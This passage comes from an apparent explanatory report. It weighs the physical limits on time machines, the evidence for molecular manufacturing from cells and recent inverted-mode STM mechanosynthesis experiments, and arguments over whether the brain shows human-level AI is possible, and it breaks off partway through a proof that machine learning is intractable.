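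Thorne and Sung-Won Kim had found this growth a year earlier. They estimated that an unknown quantum theory of gravity would take over just before the critical moment and might stop the growth before it became strong enough to do damage. Hawking thought quantum gravity would take over much later. Physicists still have no tested theory that could decide between the two views.

Bernard Kay, Marek Radzikowski and Robert Wald strengthened part of the argument in 1997 in *Quantum Field Theory on Spacetimes with a Compactly Generated Cauchy Horizon*. A Cauchy horizon is the boundary beyond which the past no longer determines what happens. It is compactly generated if the light rays that make it up all come from a limited region, as they would for a machine that somebody built. The paper proves that quantum fields that behave normally before the horizon forms have no well-defined energy at certain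 points on it. This is true even in the examples some theorists had constructed in which the energy stays finite right up to the horizon.

This shows that the standard method fails exactly where a time machine would begin to work. The method treats spacetime as a fixed background for quantum fields, and an infinite or undefined energy would strongly disturb that background. The theorem therefore cannot show what would happen. Time machines may be impossible, or physicists may only need a better theory to describe them.

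*The Quantum Boundary of Black Hole Interiors* (2026) goes further and excludes spacetimes with closed timelike curves from quantum calculations, because the usual ordering of events breaks down in them. This is a reasonable rule for a theory, but it assumes much of what needs proof. The paper also notes that the 1997 theorem does not apply to the inner horizon of a black hole, because that horizon is not compactly generated.

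### Consistency paradoxes

If a traveller killed her grandfather before he had children, she would never have been born to kill him. This contradiction shows only that no history can contain both the killing and her birth. It does not prove that travel to the past is impossible, although many people think it does.

The Russian physicist Igor Novikov proposed that only self-consistent histories happen. A traveller could visit her grandfather and try to shoot him, but the gun would jam or she would miss. Thorne and two students, Fernando Echeverria and Gunnar Klinkhammer, studied a simpler case in 1991. A billiard ball enters a wormhole, comes out earlier and seems bound to knock its younger self off course, so that it never enters. They found a consistent history in which the older ball strikes only a glancing blow. The younger ball still enters the wormhole, but at a slightly different angle,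 which is why it later strikes only a glancing blow.

Every starting position they examined had at least one consistent outcome, and many had infinitely many. A different problem had replaced the paradox, because the laws they used did not determine which outcome would occur.

Deutsch offered a quantum answer in the same year. If a switch sends its own setting back in time and then reverses it, so that "on" leads to "off" and "off" leads to "on", no definite setting is consistent. But the setting that arrives from the future could be "on" with probability *p*. Reversal changes this probability to 1 − *p*, so the loop is consistent if *p* = ½. Deutsch proved that this consistency condition always has at least one solution of this kind. He interprets the solution through the many-worlds view of quantum mechanics, in which the traveller kills her grandfather in a different branch of history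 from the one where she was born.

Novikov's principle is an assumption about which histories occur, although the billiard calculations make it plausible. Deutsch proved his result, but his rule for what happens on a time loop is also an assumption, and it alters ordinary quantum mechanics. Under his rule, an experimenter with a time loop could perfectly distinguish quantum states that nobody can distinguish with certainty under the standard theory. The two proposals show that the paradoxes do not make time travel logically impossible.

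### Growing older on a loop

The second law of thermodynamics poses another difficulty for time travel. Carlo Rovelli argues in *Can we travel to the past?* (2019) that entropy depends only on a system's present state, so it must return to its original value when the system completes a closed loop in time, and cannot increase all the way round. But people remember the past, make decisions and age only because entropy increases. Rovelli accepts that general relativity permits closed timelike curves, but denies that anyone could experience one as an ordinary journey into the past.

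Nikitenko (2021), in *Some thermodynamic features in space-times with violation of causality*, replies that a traveller can lose entropy to their surroundings, as food does in a refrigerator that warms the kitchen. The traveller's entropy can then rise and fall round the loop without breaking the second law. Nikitenko also distinguishes a closed path from one that crosses itself. In most time-travel stories the traveller arrives older, meets their younger self and lives on, so their path never closes and their entropy need not return to its starting value.

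*Life on a closed timelike curve* (Gavassino, 2024) examines a spaceship whose history forms a closed loop. The ship's entropy must have a lowest and a highest point on the loop. Since entropy increases, on average, from the lowest to the highest along both halves of the loop, people on board would experience two separate histories with the same beginning and the same end. Neither would seem to them like a return to the past. Gavassino also shows, for a loop with a particular symmetry, that ordinary quantum mechanics brings everything on the ship back to its original state, so an astronaut's memories of the trip would disappear before it ended. In this case, Novikov's self-consistency principle follows from the calculation and doesn't have to be assumed separately.

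These results still allow closed timelike curves, but they make it seem impossible to take the most familiar kind of trip, in which the traveller goes round the whole loop and remembers it.

### How strong each barrier is

The table ranks the barriers by how well experiments have tested the laws behind them.

| Rank | Barrier | What it blocks | Evidence for the underlying law | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
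| 1 | Conservation of momentum and energy | Sealed engines that move themselves; machines that create energy | Experiments in every branch of physics, with no confirmed violation | Very little in a laboratory; total energy is hard to define for an expanding universe |
| 2 | Second law of thermodynamics | Engines that run on surrounding heat alone | Equally broad, but the law is statistical | Brief reversals occur at microscopic scales |
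| 3 | Hawking's theorem on negative energy | Compact time machines made of ordinary matter | Strong tests of general relativity with planets, pulsars and gravitational waves | Negative energy exists |
| 4 | Quantum inequalities | Large amounts of long-lasting negative energy | Quantum field theory is very well tested, but these limits are not | The theorems cover fields that do not interact |
| 5 | Kay, Radzikowski and Wald's theorem | A consistent standard theory of the moment a time machine starts | No direct test of quantum fields near such a horizon | The method may simply fail there |
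| 6 | Hawking's chronology protection conjecture | All closed timelike curves | None, because it depends on quantum gravity | Nobody has proved it |

The table omits the consistency paradoxes because they are not based on a physical law, and Novikov and Deutsch both found ways to avoid them.

A forecaster can put the chance that physics permits the EmDrive at practically zero. The conservation laws would exclude it even without tests, and the Dresden group found no thrust when it tested the drive. The chance that physics permits a time machine is low, but nobody has a sound way to quantify it. The six barriers to a time machine are weak, and they do not add up to a strong one because most of the arguments depend on one another. The quantum inequalities matter only because a time machine needs negative energy, and the last two rows both concern the moment when the machine starts.

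A complete quantum theory of gravity could prove or refute the chronology protection conjecture. Even if the conjecture were false, anyone building a time machine would still need a wormhole, a way to move one of its mouths at nearly the speed of light, and a planet's worth of negative energy, which may be impossible to collect under quantum theory.

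## Molecular manufacturing: from living cells to diamond-like machines

Molecular manufacturing means making products by guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions, so that nearly every atom ends up where the designer wants it. Posch (2026) explains in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* that chemists generally put compounds together in conditions where they will react and assemble themselves. Drexler proposed that tiny machines could instead build hard solids such as diamond by pressing molecules together at exact places, a process he called mechanosynthesis.

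No known physical law forbids molecular manufacturing, so the proposal has more in common with early rocketry than with the EmDrive. It also has an advantage over early rocketry, since every living cell already contains machines that assemble molecules. The dispute is mostly about how strongly those machines support the feasibility of others built from very different materials.

### What cells prove

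A ribosome is a molecular machine that builds proteins. It is about 20 to 30 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). It reads a strand of messenger RNA three letters at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid. A smaller carrier molecule, transfer RNA, brings that amino acid to the ribosome, which holds it against the end of the growing chain until a bond forms. The ribosome then moves on to the next three letters.

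A bacterial ribosome adds roughly 15 to 20 amino acids a second and gets about one in every 1,000 to 10,000 wrong. At one error in 3,000, nine out of ten copies of a 300-amino-acid protein contain no mistake. The ribosome gets much of this accuracy by checking each carrier molecule that brings an amino acid twice, with an energy-releasing step between the checks. If each check lets through one wrong carrier in 100, the two together let through one in 10,000. Cells copy their DNA even more accurately. Bacterial enzymes add up to about 1,000 letters a second, and proofreading and repair leave about one error per billion letters or fewer.

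Cells also contain motors. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's main fuel, has a rotor, and a flow of protons turns it more than 100 times a second, as a stream turns a water wheel. Kinesin is a protein that walks along fibres carrying cargo. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that kinesin takes up to 200 steps a second. Each step is 8 nanometres long, so at that rate it covers about 1.6 thousandths of a millimetre per second.

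Algae combine all this machinery into solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and some can double their numbers in less than a day. Bacteria can multiply even faster. A bacterial ribosome's protein contains about 7,500 amino acids, so at full speed a ribosome can make the protein for another one in about six minutes.

Physical law therefore permits machines that assemble molecules from coded instructions, run on molecular motors and copy themselves from cheap ingredients.

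### What cells do not do

A ribosome can only make chains from about twenty standard amino acids. The finished chain then folds by itself, mostly under weak forces. Cells make other materials indirectly, by building enzymes that help produce the minerals in bone or the tough polymer in wood. No known organism builds diamond by placing carbon atoms at chosen points, and none can make whatever product a designer asks for.

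Cells work in water, using fairly stable ingredients that react only with an enzyme. Drexler's machines would use far more reactive fragments, which would react with any water they touched, so the machines would have to work in a vacuum.

The physicist Richard Feynman stayed closer to the natural precedent in his 1959 lecture "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He estimated that all the books in the world contained about 10¹⁵ bits, and that at 100 atoms per bit they would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He knew this was a cautious figure because DNA stores a bit in about 50 atoms. DNA already stored information at the density he needed. Drexler's proposal changes the material, the surroundings and the product, so the existence of cells doesn't show whether it would work.

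### Drexler's case for stiff machines

*Nanosystems* (1992) fills this gap with exploratory engineering, the method Drexler compared with early rocketry. One of its central calculations concerns heat. At room temperature every part of a machine jiggles, and a tool that jiggles too far may put its atoms in the wrong place. If a spring-like support with stiffness *k* holds the tool, the typical sideways error σ in any one direction is

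σ² = *k*ᴮ*T* ÷ *k*

where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*ᴮ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. A bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.15 nanometres long.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reaction fails if the tool is more than *d* = 0.1 nanometres off target. The chance of this is

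P = e^(−*d*²/2σ²)

which comes to about 6 in a million. Doubling the stiffness squares this probability and reduces it to about 3 in 100 billion. But a soft support with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would let the tool wander by 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of the bond it was trying to make. Drexler chose diamond-like materials largely because they are so stiff.

Small machines can also work quickly because their parts travel only short distances. An arm that moves its tip 100 nanometres at a modest 10 centimetres per second finishes in a millionth of a second. Drexler used speeds of this order to design a desktop factory that would weigh about a kilogram and make about a kilogram of product an hour.

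His computers use sliding diamond rods because in 1992 he could calculate their behaviour more reliably than that of tiny electronic circuits. One of the best-known designs of this kind is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, roughly a third as many as in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood.

Robert Freitas, an American nanotechnology theorist, applied the same approach to medicine in 1998 by designing an artificial red blood cell, essentially a microscopic pressure tank with a diamond or sapphire wall. He calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres but planned to fill it to only 1,000. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it would still deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells.

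Freitas's safety margin allows for errors in the estimated strength of the wall, which is the best understood part of the design, but it does not help with making a flawless hollow crystal, which nobody knows how to do. *Nanosystems* has a similar weakness. Engineers can measure the stiffness and strength of diamond, but the factory also depends on many chemical reactions between tools and workpieces that nobody had tried in 1992. The closest experiment was in 1989, when IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. Those atoms rested on a metal surface without forming the strong covalent bonds that hold diamond together.

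### Biology as a lower bound

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that biology sets only a lower bound on what technology can do. In their view, evolution would probably have missed diamond machines even if they were possible and useful, so it is less strange than it seems that none evolved in billions of years.

Part of their argument is that evolution is slow. In a simple model, a mutation that gives its carriers an advantage *s* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N*. With an advantage of 3 per cent and a population of 100,000, that is about 768 generations. Most such mutations die out by chance before spreading through the population.

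Evolution is also unlikely to produce designs that only work once several parts are in place. If an improvement needs five genes and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. Natural selection has little effect on an advantage that appears so rarely. Yudkowsky and Soares think freely rotating wheels are an example, since evolution seems to have produced them only three times, all at the scale of molecules. A molecular arm that places atoms would be useless until it was complete, so they would not expect evolution to produce one.

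Their last point is that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are much weaker than the covalent bonds along its chain, by a factor of at least ten and possibly hundreds. This makes proteins easier to evolve, because a small change often produces a slightly different protein that still works. A rigid, tightly bonded structure would have far fewer useful variations for natural selection to act on.

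These arguments make the lack of natural diamond machines much less surprising, but they give no evidence that such machines would work, because evolution would have missed them whether or not they were possible. What counts as a "lower bound" also depends on the property being compared. Diamond is far stiffer than any protein, but spider silk can be about as strong as good steel, even though it relies heavily on weak hydrogen bonds to hold its protein chains together. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the molecular wheels "incredibly thermodynamically efficient", so engineers may have little room to improve their efficiency.

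### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, published the best-known objections to molecular manufacturing in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that in a typical reaction five to fifteen atoms move in a complicated way within a space about a nanometre across. Controlling them all would take many mechanical fingers, which would not all fit because they too would be made of atoms (the "fat fingers" problem). An atom might also bond to the finger carrying it and fail to come off at its destination (the "sticky fingers" problem).

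Drexler and several colleagues replied the same year, and he continued the argument in open letters and in an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in December 2003. He said his machines did not need a finger for every atom. A tool would hold one reactive group and bring it to the right place, and the ordinary forces between atoms would complete the reaction. Enzymes and ribosomes already assemble molecules without such fingers.

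Smalley accepted the comparison but used it to argue against Drexler. He said that if the machines resembled ribosomes, they would need water and could make only the sort of things that living organisms make, which do not include steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his factories would use stiff positioning devices in a vacuum, without water or enzymes.

Smalley overstated the need for water. Chemists had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents with almost no water. But his reply exposed a gap in Drexler's argument, because Drexler cited ribosomes to show that positioning molecules works while proposing to leave out most of the chemistry that ribosomes use. The sticky fingers problem was also a reasonable concern, since whether a fragment leaves its tool depends on which bond breaks first, and as of 2003 no experiment had tested this for the tools Drexler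 needed.

### The case for soft machines

Richard Jones, a British physicist and the author of *Soft Machines* (2004), raised a different objection. He argued that engineers should not expect designs borrowed from large machines to suit the very different conditions inside a cell. He did not argue that Drexler's machines would break a law of physics.

At room temperature, water molecules constantly knock a tiny machine part about. The water also slows it as treacle would slow a larger part, and surfaces tend to stick together when they touch. Cells exploit these conditions. A protein folds because thermal motion lets it try many shapes and because water drives its oily parts together. Kinesin's free foot finds its next foothold partly by random motion, and the fuel mainly keeps the steps going in one direction. Each step uses only about 20 to 25 *k*ᴮ*T* of energy from the fuel, so kinesin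 could not overpower the knocks even if it were stiffer. Jones concluded that soft machines, which use water and thermal motion, are a better model for nanotechnology than miniature clockwork.

In 2005 he listed six problems that supporters of Drexler's approach should solve:

- whether small pieces of diamond keep their shape, since atoms at a bare surface tend to rearrange
- whether thermal motion leaves the parts precise enough
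- how much energy friction would waste
- how to build a motor
- how to bring raw materials into the vacuum without letting in water and other contaminants
- what sequence of steps would lead from present tools to the first machine

Drexler had worked on several of these problems. His stiffness calculation deals with thermal motion, and he designed rotors to pick out the right molecules and pass them through the factory wall. The last problem is harder to answer with calculations about a finished machine, because it concerns how to get to that machine. Drexler's first paper on the subject, in 1981, proposed starting with artificial proteins and using them to build better tools. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest starting with ribosomes. The first machines built this way would be soft, and Jones and Drexler would disagree mainly about how different later machines could be from biological ones.

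In 2003 the US Congress asked for a study of whether manufacturing at the molecular scale was technically feasible. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published its findings in *A Matter of Size* (2006). The report did not find the idea impossible, but it concluded that although theorists could calculate the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such manufacturing, nobody could yet predict them reliably. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations and connect them to the theoretical models.

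### An inverted microscope

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has since carried out experiments of this kind. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company pay for the work. The researchers include Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who had both studied the theory of mechanosynthesis for more than twenty years.

The experiments use a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. The usual version holds a sharp metal tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. This current changes about tenfold when the gap changes by a tenth of a nanometre, so the microscope can map single atoms. It can also move them, but researchers rarely know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, which makes the tip's chemistry hard to control.

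Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this problem by reversing the usual positions of tip and sample. The moving part is a silicon pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall, which the researchers heat to 1,200 °C to give it a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules scattered on the surface below each act as a sharp tip that images the pyramid's top. Moving the pyramid to another molecule changes the tip while keeping the same spot in view.

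The molecules also serve as tools. Each has a rigid carbon cage containing one germanium atom, three legs that anchor it to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms at the top, capped by a protective iodine atom. A higher voltage knocks off the iodine and leaves the carbon pair highly reactive.

In the first test, the tool pulled single hydrogen atoms off the pyramid's hydrogen-coated top. The group calculated that an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts blocks this reaction when the gap is wide, but disappears as the gap narrows. The full barrier is more than 3,000 times the thermal energy, *kT*, at the experiment's temperature of 4.4 kelvin, so heat could not have driven the reaction. The researchers set the voltage to zero and pushed the two sides together, and the tool removed the intended atom in 27 of 28 trials.

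### Placing carbon

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the same tool to add atoms. They worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero (4 K) and placed each carbon pair as follows:

1. They remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon, leaving a reactive site on each side of a groove between two rows of atoms.
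2. They knock the iodine off a tool at a safe distance from the building site.
3. They line the tool up with the middle of the groove, set the voltage to zero and bring the two sides together, then pull them apart and take an image. If nothing has changed, they try again, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time.
4. Once the tool gets close enough, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon. As the tool pulls back, the bond between the carbon and the germanium breaks, and the pair tips over and attaches to the second reactive site.
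5. They move to a fresh tool, inspect the result and begin the next placement.

The group repeated this to make an X out of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The pairs are not joined to each other, so the X is not a single carbon object. In other experiments, they added a second pair on top of the first to make a chain of four carbon atoms standing on the silicon. Nobody had reported this structure before, and it is the longest chain they set out to make.

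Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the tool on bare silicon, where every surface atom is reactive. The tool left its carbon behind only slightly more than half the time and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They then replaced the germanium with carbon to strengthen the bond inside the tool, and shortened its legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, even at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

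The last column of the table gives the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated by the method the company's researchers use.

| Operation | Surface | Successes | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | Hydrogen-coated | 27 of 28 | 96% | 82–99% |
| Place a carbon pair | Hydrogen-coated | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | Hydrogen-coated | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
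| Extend one pair to four carbons | Hydrogen-coated | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair | Hydrogen-coated | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |
| Place a carbon pair | Bare | 107 of 197 | 54% | 47–61% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool, 4 K | Bare | 63 of 63 | 100% | 94–100% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the new tool, 77 K | Bare | 100 of 100 | 100% | 96–100% |

If failures at different steps are independent, all four carbon steps on the coated surface would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. The new tool had perfect scores, but it could still fail a few per cent of the time.

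The group identified the carbon structures by comparing microscope images with simulated ones and by observing changes in how the tool produced images. The match is good, but the simulated image of the four-carbon chain has a feature that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues attribute the difference to limited resolution.

All the authors work or have worked for the company, which hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents on parts of the method. Blue and colleagues keep the underlying data private as intellectual property, though they will consider academic requests. In Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a researcher at the company writes that it had earlier filed patent applications instead of publishing journal articles. Before releasing the silicon paper, the group used Microsoft's Copilot to imitate peer reviewers'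 comments, which is a poor substitute for real peer review. A 2026 conference abstract by Blue, Ahmed and colleagues, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, lists the microscope paper as submitted for peer review. By October 2026 no journal seems to have published any of the three papers, and no other laboratory seems to have reported a replication.

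### Which objections the experiments answer

If the results hold up, they answer Smalley's two objections for the reactions the group tested. One tool was enough to steer each reaction because the silicon crystal held most of the other atoms in place. The carbon also detached from the tool more than nine times out of ten on the coated surface. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a publication about cryonics (preserving people at low temperature in the hope of reviving them), concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems, not fundamental prohibitions. Cryonics supporters have an interest in this conclusion because they hope molecular machines will one day repair frozen tissue, but the evidence supports it for these reactions. The experiments also answer Smalley's claim about water, since they took place in an ultra-high vacuum.

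The sticky fingers problem was real, though. On bare silicon, the same tool failed to deposit its carbon in nearly half the trials, and the high success rate returned only when hydrogen covered the surrounding atoms. Theory was also an unreliable guide. Calculations put the bond that had to break at 5.200 electronvolts and the bond that had to survive at 5.139, which suggests that the carbon would stay with the tool slightly more often than not, but it usually left. Theory did better with the redesigned tool, where the researchers expected the stronger bond to favour removing silicon, and it did. The National Research Council's caution about relying on calculated performance therefore still looks justified.

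The experiments do less to answer Jones's objections. At 4 K, thermal energy is about 75 times smaller than at room temperature, so the tool hardly jiggles. The tests at 77 K are more demanding, but that is still only about a quarter of room temperature. The experiments include no moving parts that rub together, no motor and no raw material supplied from outside. A few carbon atoms on silicon also can't show whether a small diamond part would keep its shape.

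### From eighteen atoms to one gram

At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.93¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0007. Drexler-style products need many more steps. Placing 3,500 atoms in pairs, enough for the planetary gear, takes 1,750 steps. To make half the gears perfect on the first attempt, the failure rate would have to fall from 7 per cent to about 0.04 per cent, or one step in 2,500, which is similar to the error rate of a ribosome.

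Correcting errors would make this easier. Blue and colleagues can inspect each result with the microscope before the next step, and in one case they found and removed an unwanted silicon atom. But some errors block the site or damage its surroundings, and the group has no general way to undo a misplaced carbon pair.

Speed is a bigger problem. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single tool placing two atoms per second would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ years, tens of thousands of times the age of the universe. The present method is even slower, because it takes a new image after every small approach. Smalley made a similar calculation in 2001 for an imaginary machine that placed a billion atoms per second, and found that it would still need 19 million years to make about 30 grams.

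Making a gram a day would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ tools working in parallel, each placing two atoms per second. Around the year 2000, IBM built an experimental memory device with 1,024 microscope tips, a large number for the time. Nobody could assemble 3 × 10¹⁷ machines one at a time, so Drexler's factories depend on machines that help build more machines.

One self-copying machine could become that many in only 58 doublings, but each doubling has to be fast. Suppose a machine contains a billion atoms. If it placed two atoms per second, it would take 16 years to copy itself, and 58 doublings would take more than 900 years. At a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in about 17 minutes. Because each machine would work faster, fewer would be needed, and 40 doublings would produce enough in about 11 hours.

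For half of those copies to be perfect, the machine could make no more than about 7 errors in every 10 billion placements. Cells copy DNA with roughly this accuracy, but they don't need to build the rest of themselves so accurately, because they can replace faulty proteins. A self-copying diamond machine would need either this accuracy throughout or a similar tolerance for faulty parts.

The tools are another obstacle to self-copying. Each one works only once, and chemists make it by ordinary methods before the experiment begins. A factory would need to reload its tools and eventually make new ones, and it would need more kinds of reaction. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts suggest that the company will next work on groups that contain hydrogen as well as carbon.

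### Feasible, but how soon?

Hanson, the economist who accepted Drexler's physics but questioned his timing, guessed in a 2013 post on Overcoming Bias that the world had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, with no sign of speeding up. At a steady pace, the rest would take roughly 60 to 240 years, which he rounded to one to three centuries. He asked experts for better estimates.

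Hanson thought Drexler's only reason for expecting molecular manufacturing to arrive suddenly was how fast a finished factory could work, which is not evidence of how long the first one will take to build. Hanson pointed out that jet aircraft can circle the world quickly, yet this did not mean that the first nation with any industry could take over the world.

Whether the change would be sudden depends partly on how useful incomplete versions are. If a factory is useless until it can make all its own parts, output might stay near zero for decades and then rise very fast. If simpler machines can make things people want to buy, the technology would probably spread more gradually. The company's plans fit the gradual pattern better. Cowie and colleagues mention molecular-scale electronics and silicon quantum devices as uses, where a few precisely placed atoms could be valuable even if placing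 each one took minutes.

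## Human-level AI: what the brain proves

Human-level AI is an artificial system that can do the range of cognitive work people do. Human brains already do this work on about 20 watts, so they are a natural precedent for the whole function. Birds were a weaker precedent for aeroplanes, because no known flying bird weighed as much as a man.

The brain's existence does not settle whether a digital computer could do the same work, or whether engineers could find out how to make it do so. Critics dispute both points, and even people who accept them can disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

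### The argument and its disputed premise

The argument from the brain has three premises:

1. Human brains produce general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
3. Engineers could in principle reproduce, in an artefact, whatever in a brain matters for intelligence.

If all three are true, human-level AI is possible.

The first premise is true by definition, because people set the human level. The second has strong support, because strokes and anaesthetics change how people think, and nobody has found a process in the brain that departs from ordinary physics and chemistry. A person who believes in an immaterial soul can still reject the second premise.

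Most of the dispute is about whether a brain could be made artificially. Physical laws apply to matter in the same way however it came to be arranged, so a brain assembled atom by atom would work like one that grew. Some critics reply that a thing's existence doesn't prove it could have come about in any other way. This is a fair point about how a brain could be made, since nobody knows how to assemble one, but it isn't a reason to think that physics forbids an assembled brain.

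A copied brain would be a very limited kind of AI, though, and AI companies are not trying to build one. They use digital computers, which differ from brains in material, structure and history. Closing this scope gap requires the further premise that a computer can carry out the relevant processes at a practical speed and cost. The argument doesn't establish that premise, and it gives no reason to prefer any particular method, such as training language models on text.

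The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet, so a computer simulating thought may not think. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, answers that imitating an information process can produce the real thing. For example, a computer that simulates addition produces a real sum. Searle was mainly concerned with understanding and consciousness, whereas this report defines human-level AI by the work a system can do. He also accepted that human bodies and brains are machines.

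### Gödel's theorem

The British philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can match a human mathematician. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Both men relied on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem.

Let S be a formal system, meaning a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when S cannot prove it. If S is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, then S cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that a mathematician can see that G is true, while a machine limited to S can never prove it.

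The weak point is the condition that S is consistent. The mathematician has shown only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true, and S can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that S is consistent. She may be confident of this for ordinary arithmetic, but a system that reproduced all her mathematical reasoning would be far too complicated to check. Experts make mistakes even about short lists of axioms. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Gödel's theorem also doesn't limit a machine that sometimes makes mistakes, as mathematicians do.

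Even if Penrose were right, engineers who understood the physics he proposes might still be able to build a thinking machine. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that Penrose allows human thought to be a computational process in some sense, but not one that an ordinary computer could carry out. Penrose suggested that thought depends on undiscovered physics linking quantum theory and gravity, which might act in tiny tubes inside neurons. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the necessary quantum states would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons work over thousandths of a second. Penrose's collaborators dispute the calculation. Penrose's argument is at most an apparent barrier for digital computers, since it rests on physics that nobody has established.

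### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts that system's behaviour. They also argue that no mathematics can predict complex systems, such as the brain, well enough to do this.

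Chaotic systems are hard to predict. In a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, a small error in measuring the starting position grows exponentially. If the error doubles every second, measuring the start a million times more accurately extends a useful prediction by only about 20 seconds. Nobody is likely to predict a particular brain's activity for long either.

But a machine can be intelligent without predicting what a particular brain will do. Two identical brains in slightly different rooms would soon have different thoughts, and both would still be intelligent. Similarly, weather models cannot predict where it will rain on a given day next year, but they simulate realistic storms.

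Rapaport makes a related objection, that AI researchers need only get a machine within the wide range of human ability. Self-driving cars, for instance, don't need mathematical certainty to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith also point out that a machine would have to act in a world full of complex systems. But people already do this with incomplete models of the world, and Rapaport argues that a mind has to leave out most details to act at all.

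He also separates two meanings of "cannot". Saying that we cannot model the brain may mean that nobody currently knows how, or that it is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith claim the second but mostly give evidence for the first, writing of "existing" mathematics and "known" types of model. To rule out new mathematics, they cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Their example of a true impossibility is the halting problem, which is deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, but they have no comparable proof about brains.

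The comparison with perpetual motion therefore fails, because conservation of energy rules out every design, including those nobody has thought of, while Landgrebe and Smith only list methods that don't work. Their list is much like the list of energy sources that Clarke's imaginary physicist of 1890 thought was complete.

One of their claims now looks wrong. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport observes that ChatGPT arguably produces such responses, although he distinguishes this from understanding language.

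### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, do offer a proof. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and so that human-level AI is possible in principle. They argue that creating it by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the time and data it takes grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough. If they are right, the brain precedent still holds but the main route people are trying is closed.

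They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program *A*, no larger than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation, and |*B*| and |*B*ₛ| are the sizes of the two sets. The situation's description has length *n*, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but not too fast. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time.

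The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution:

1. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that telling these cases apart is intractable, given standard assumptions.
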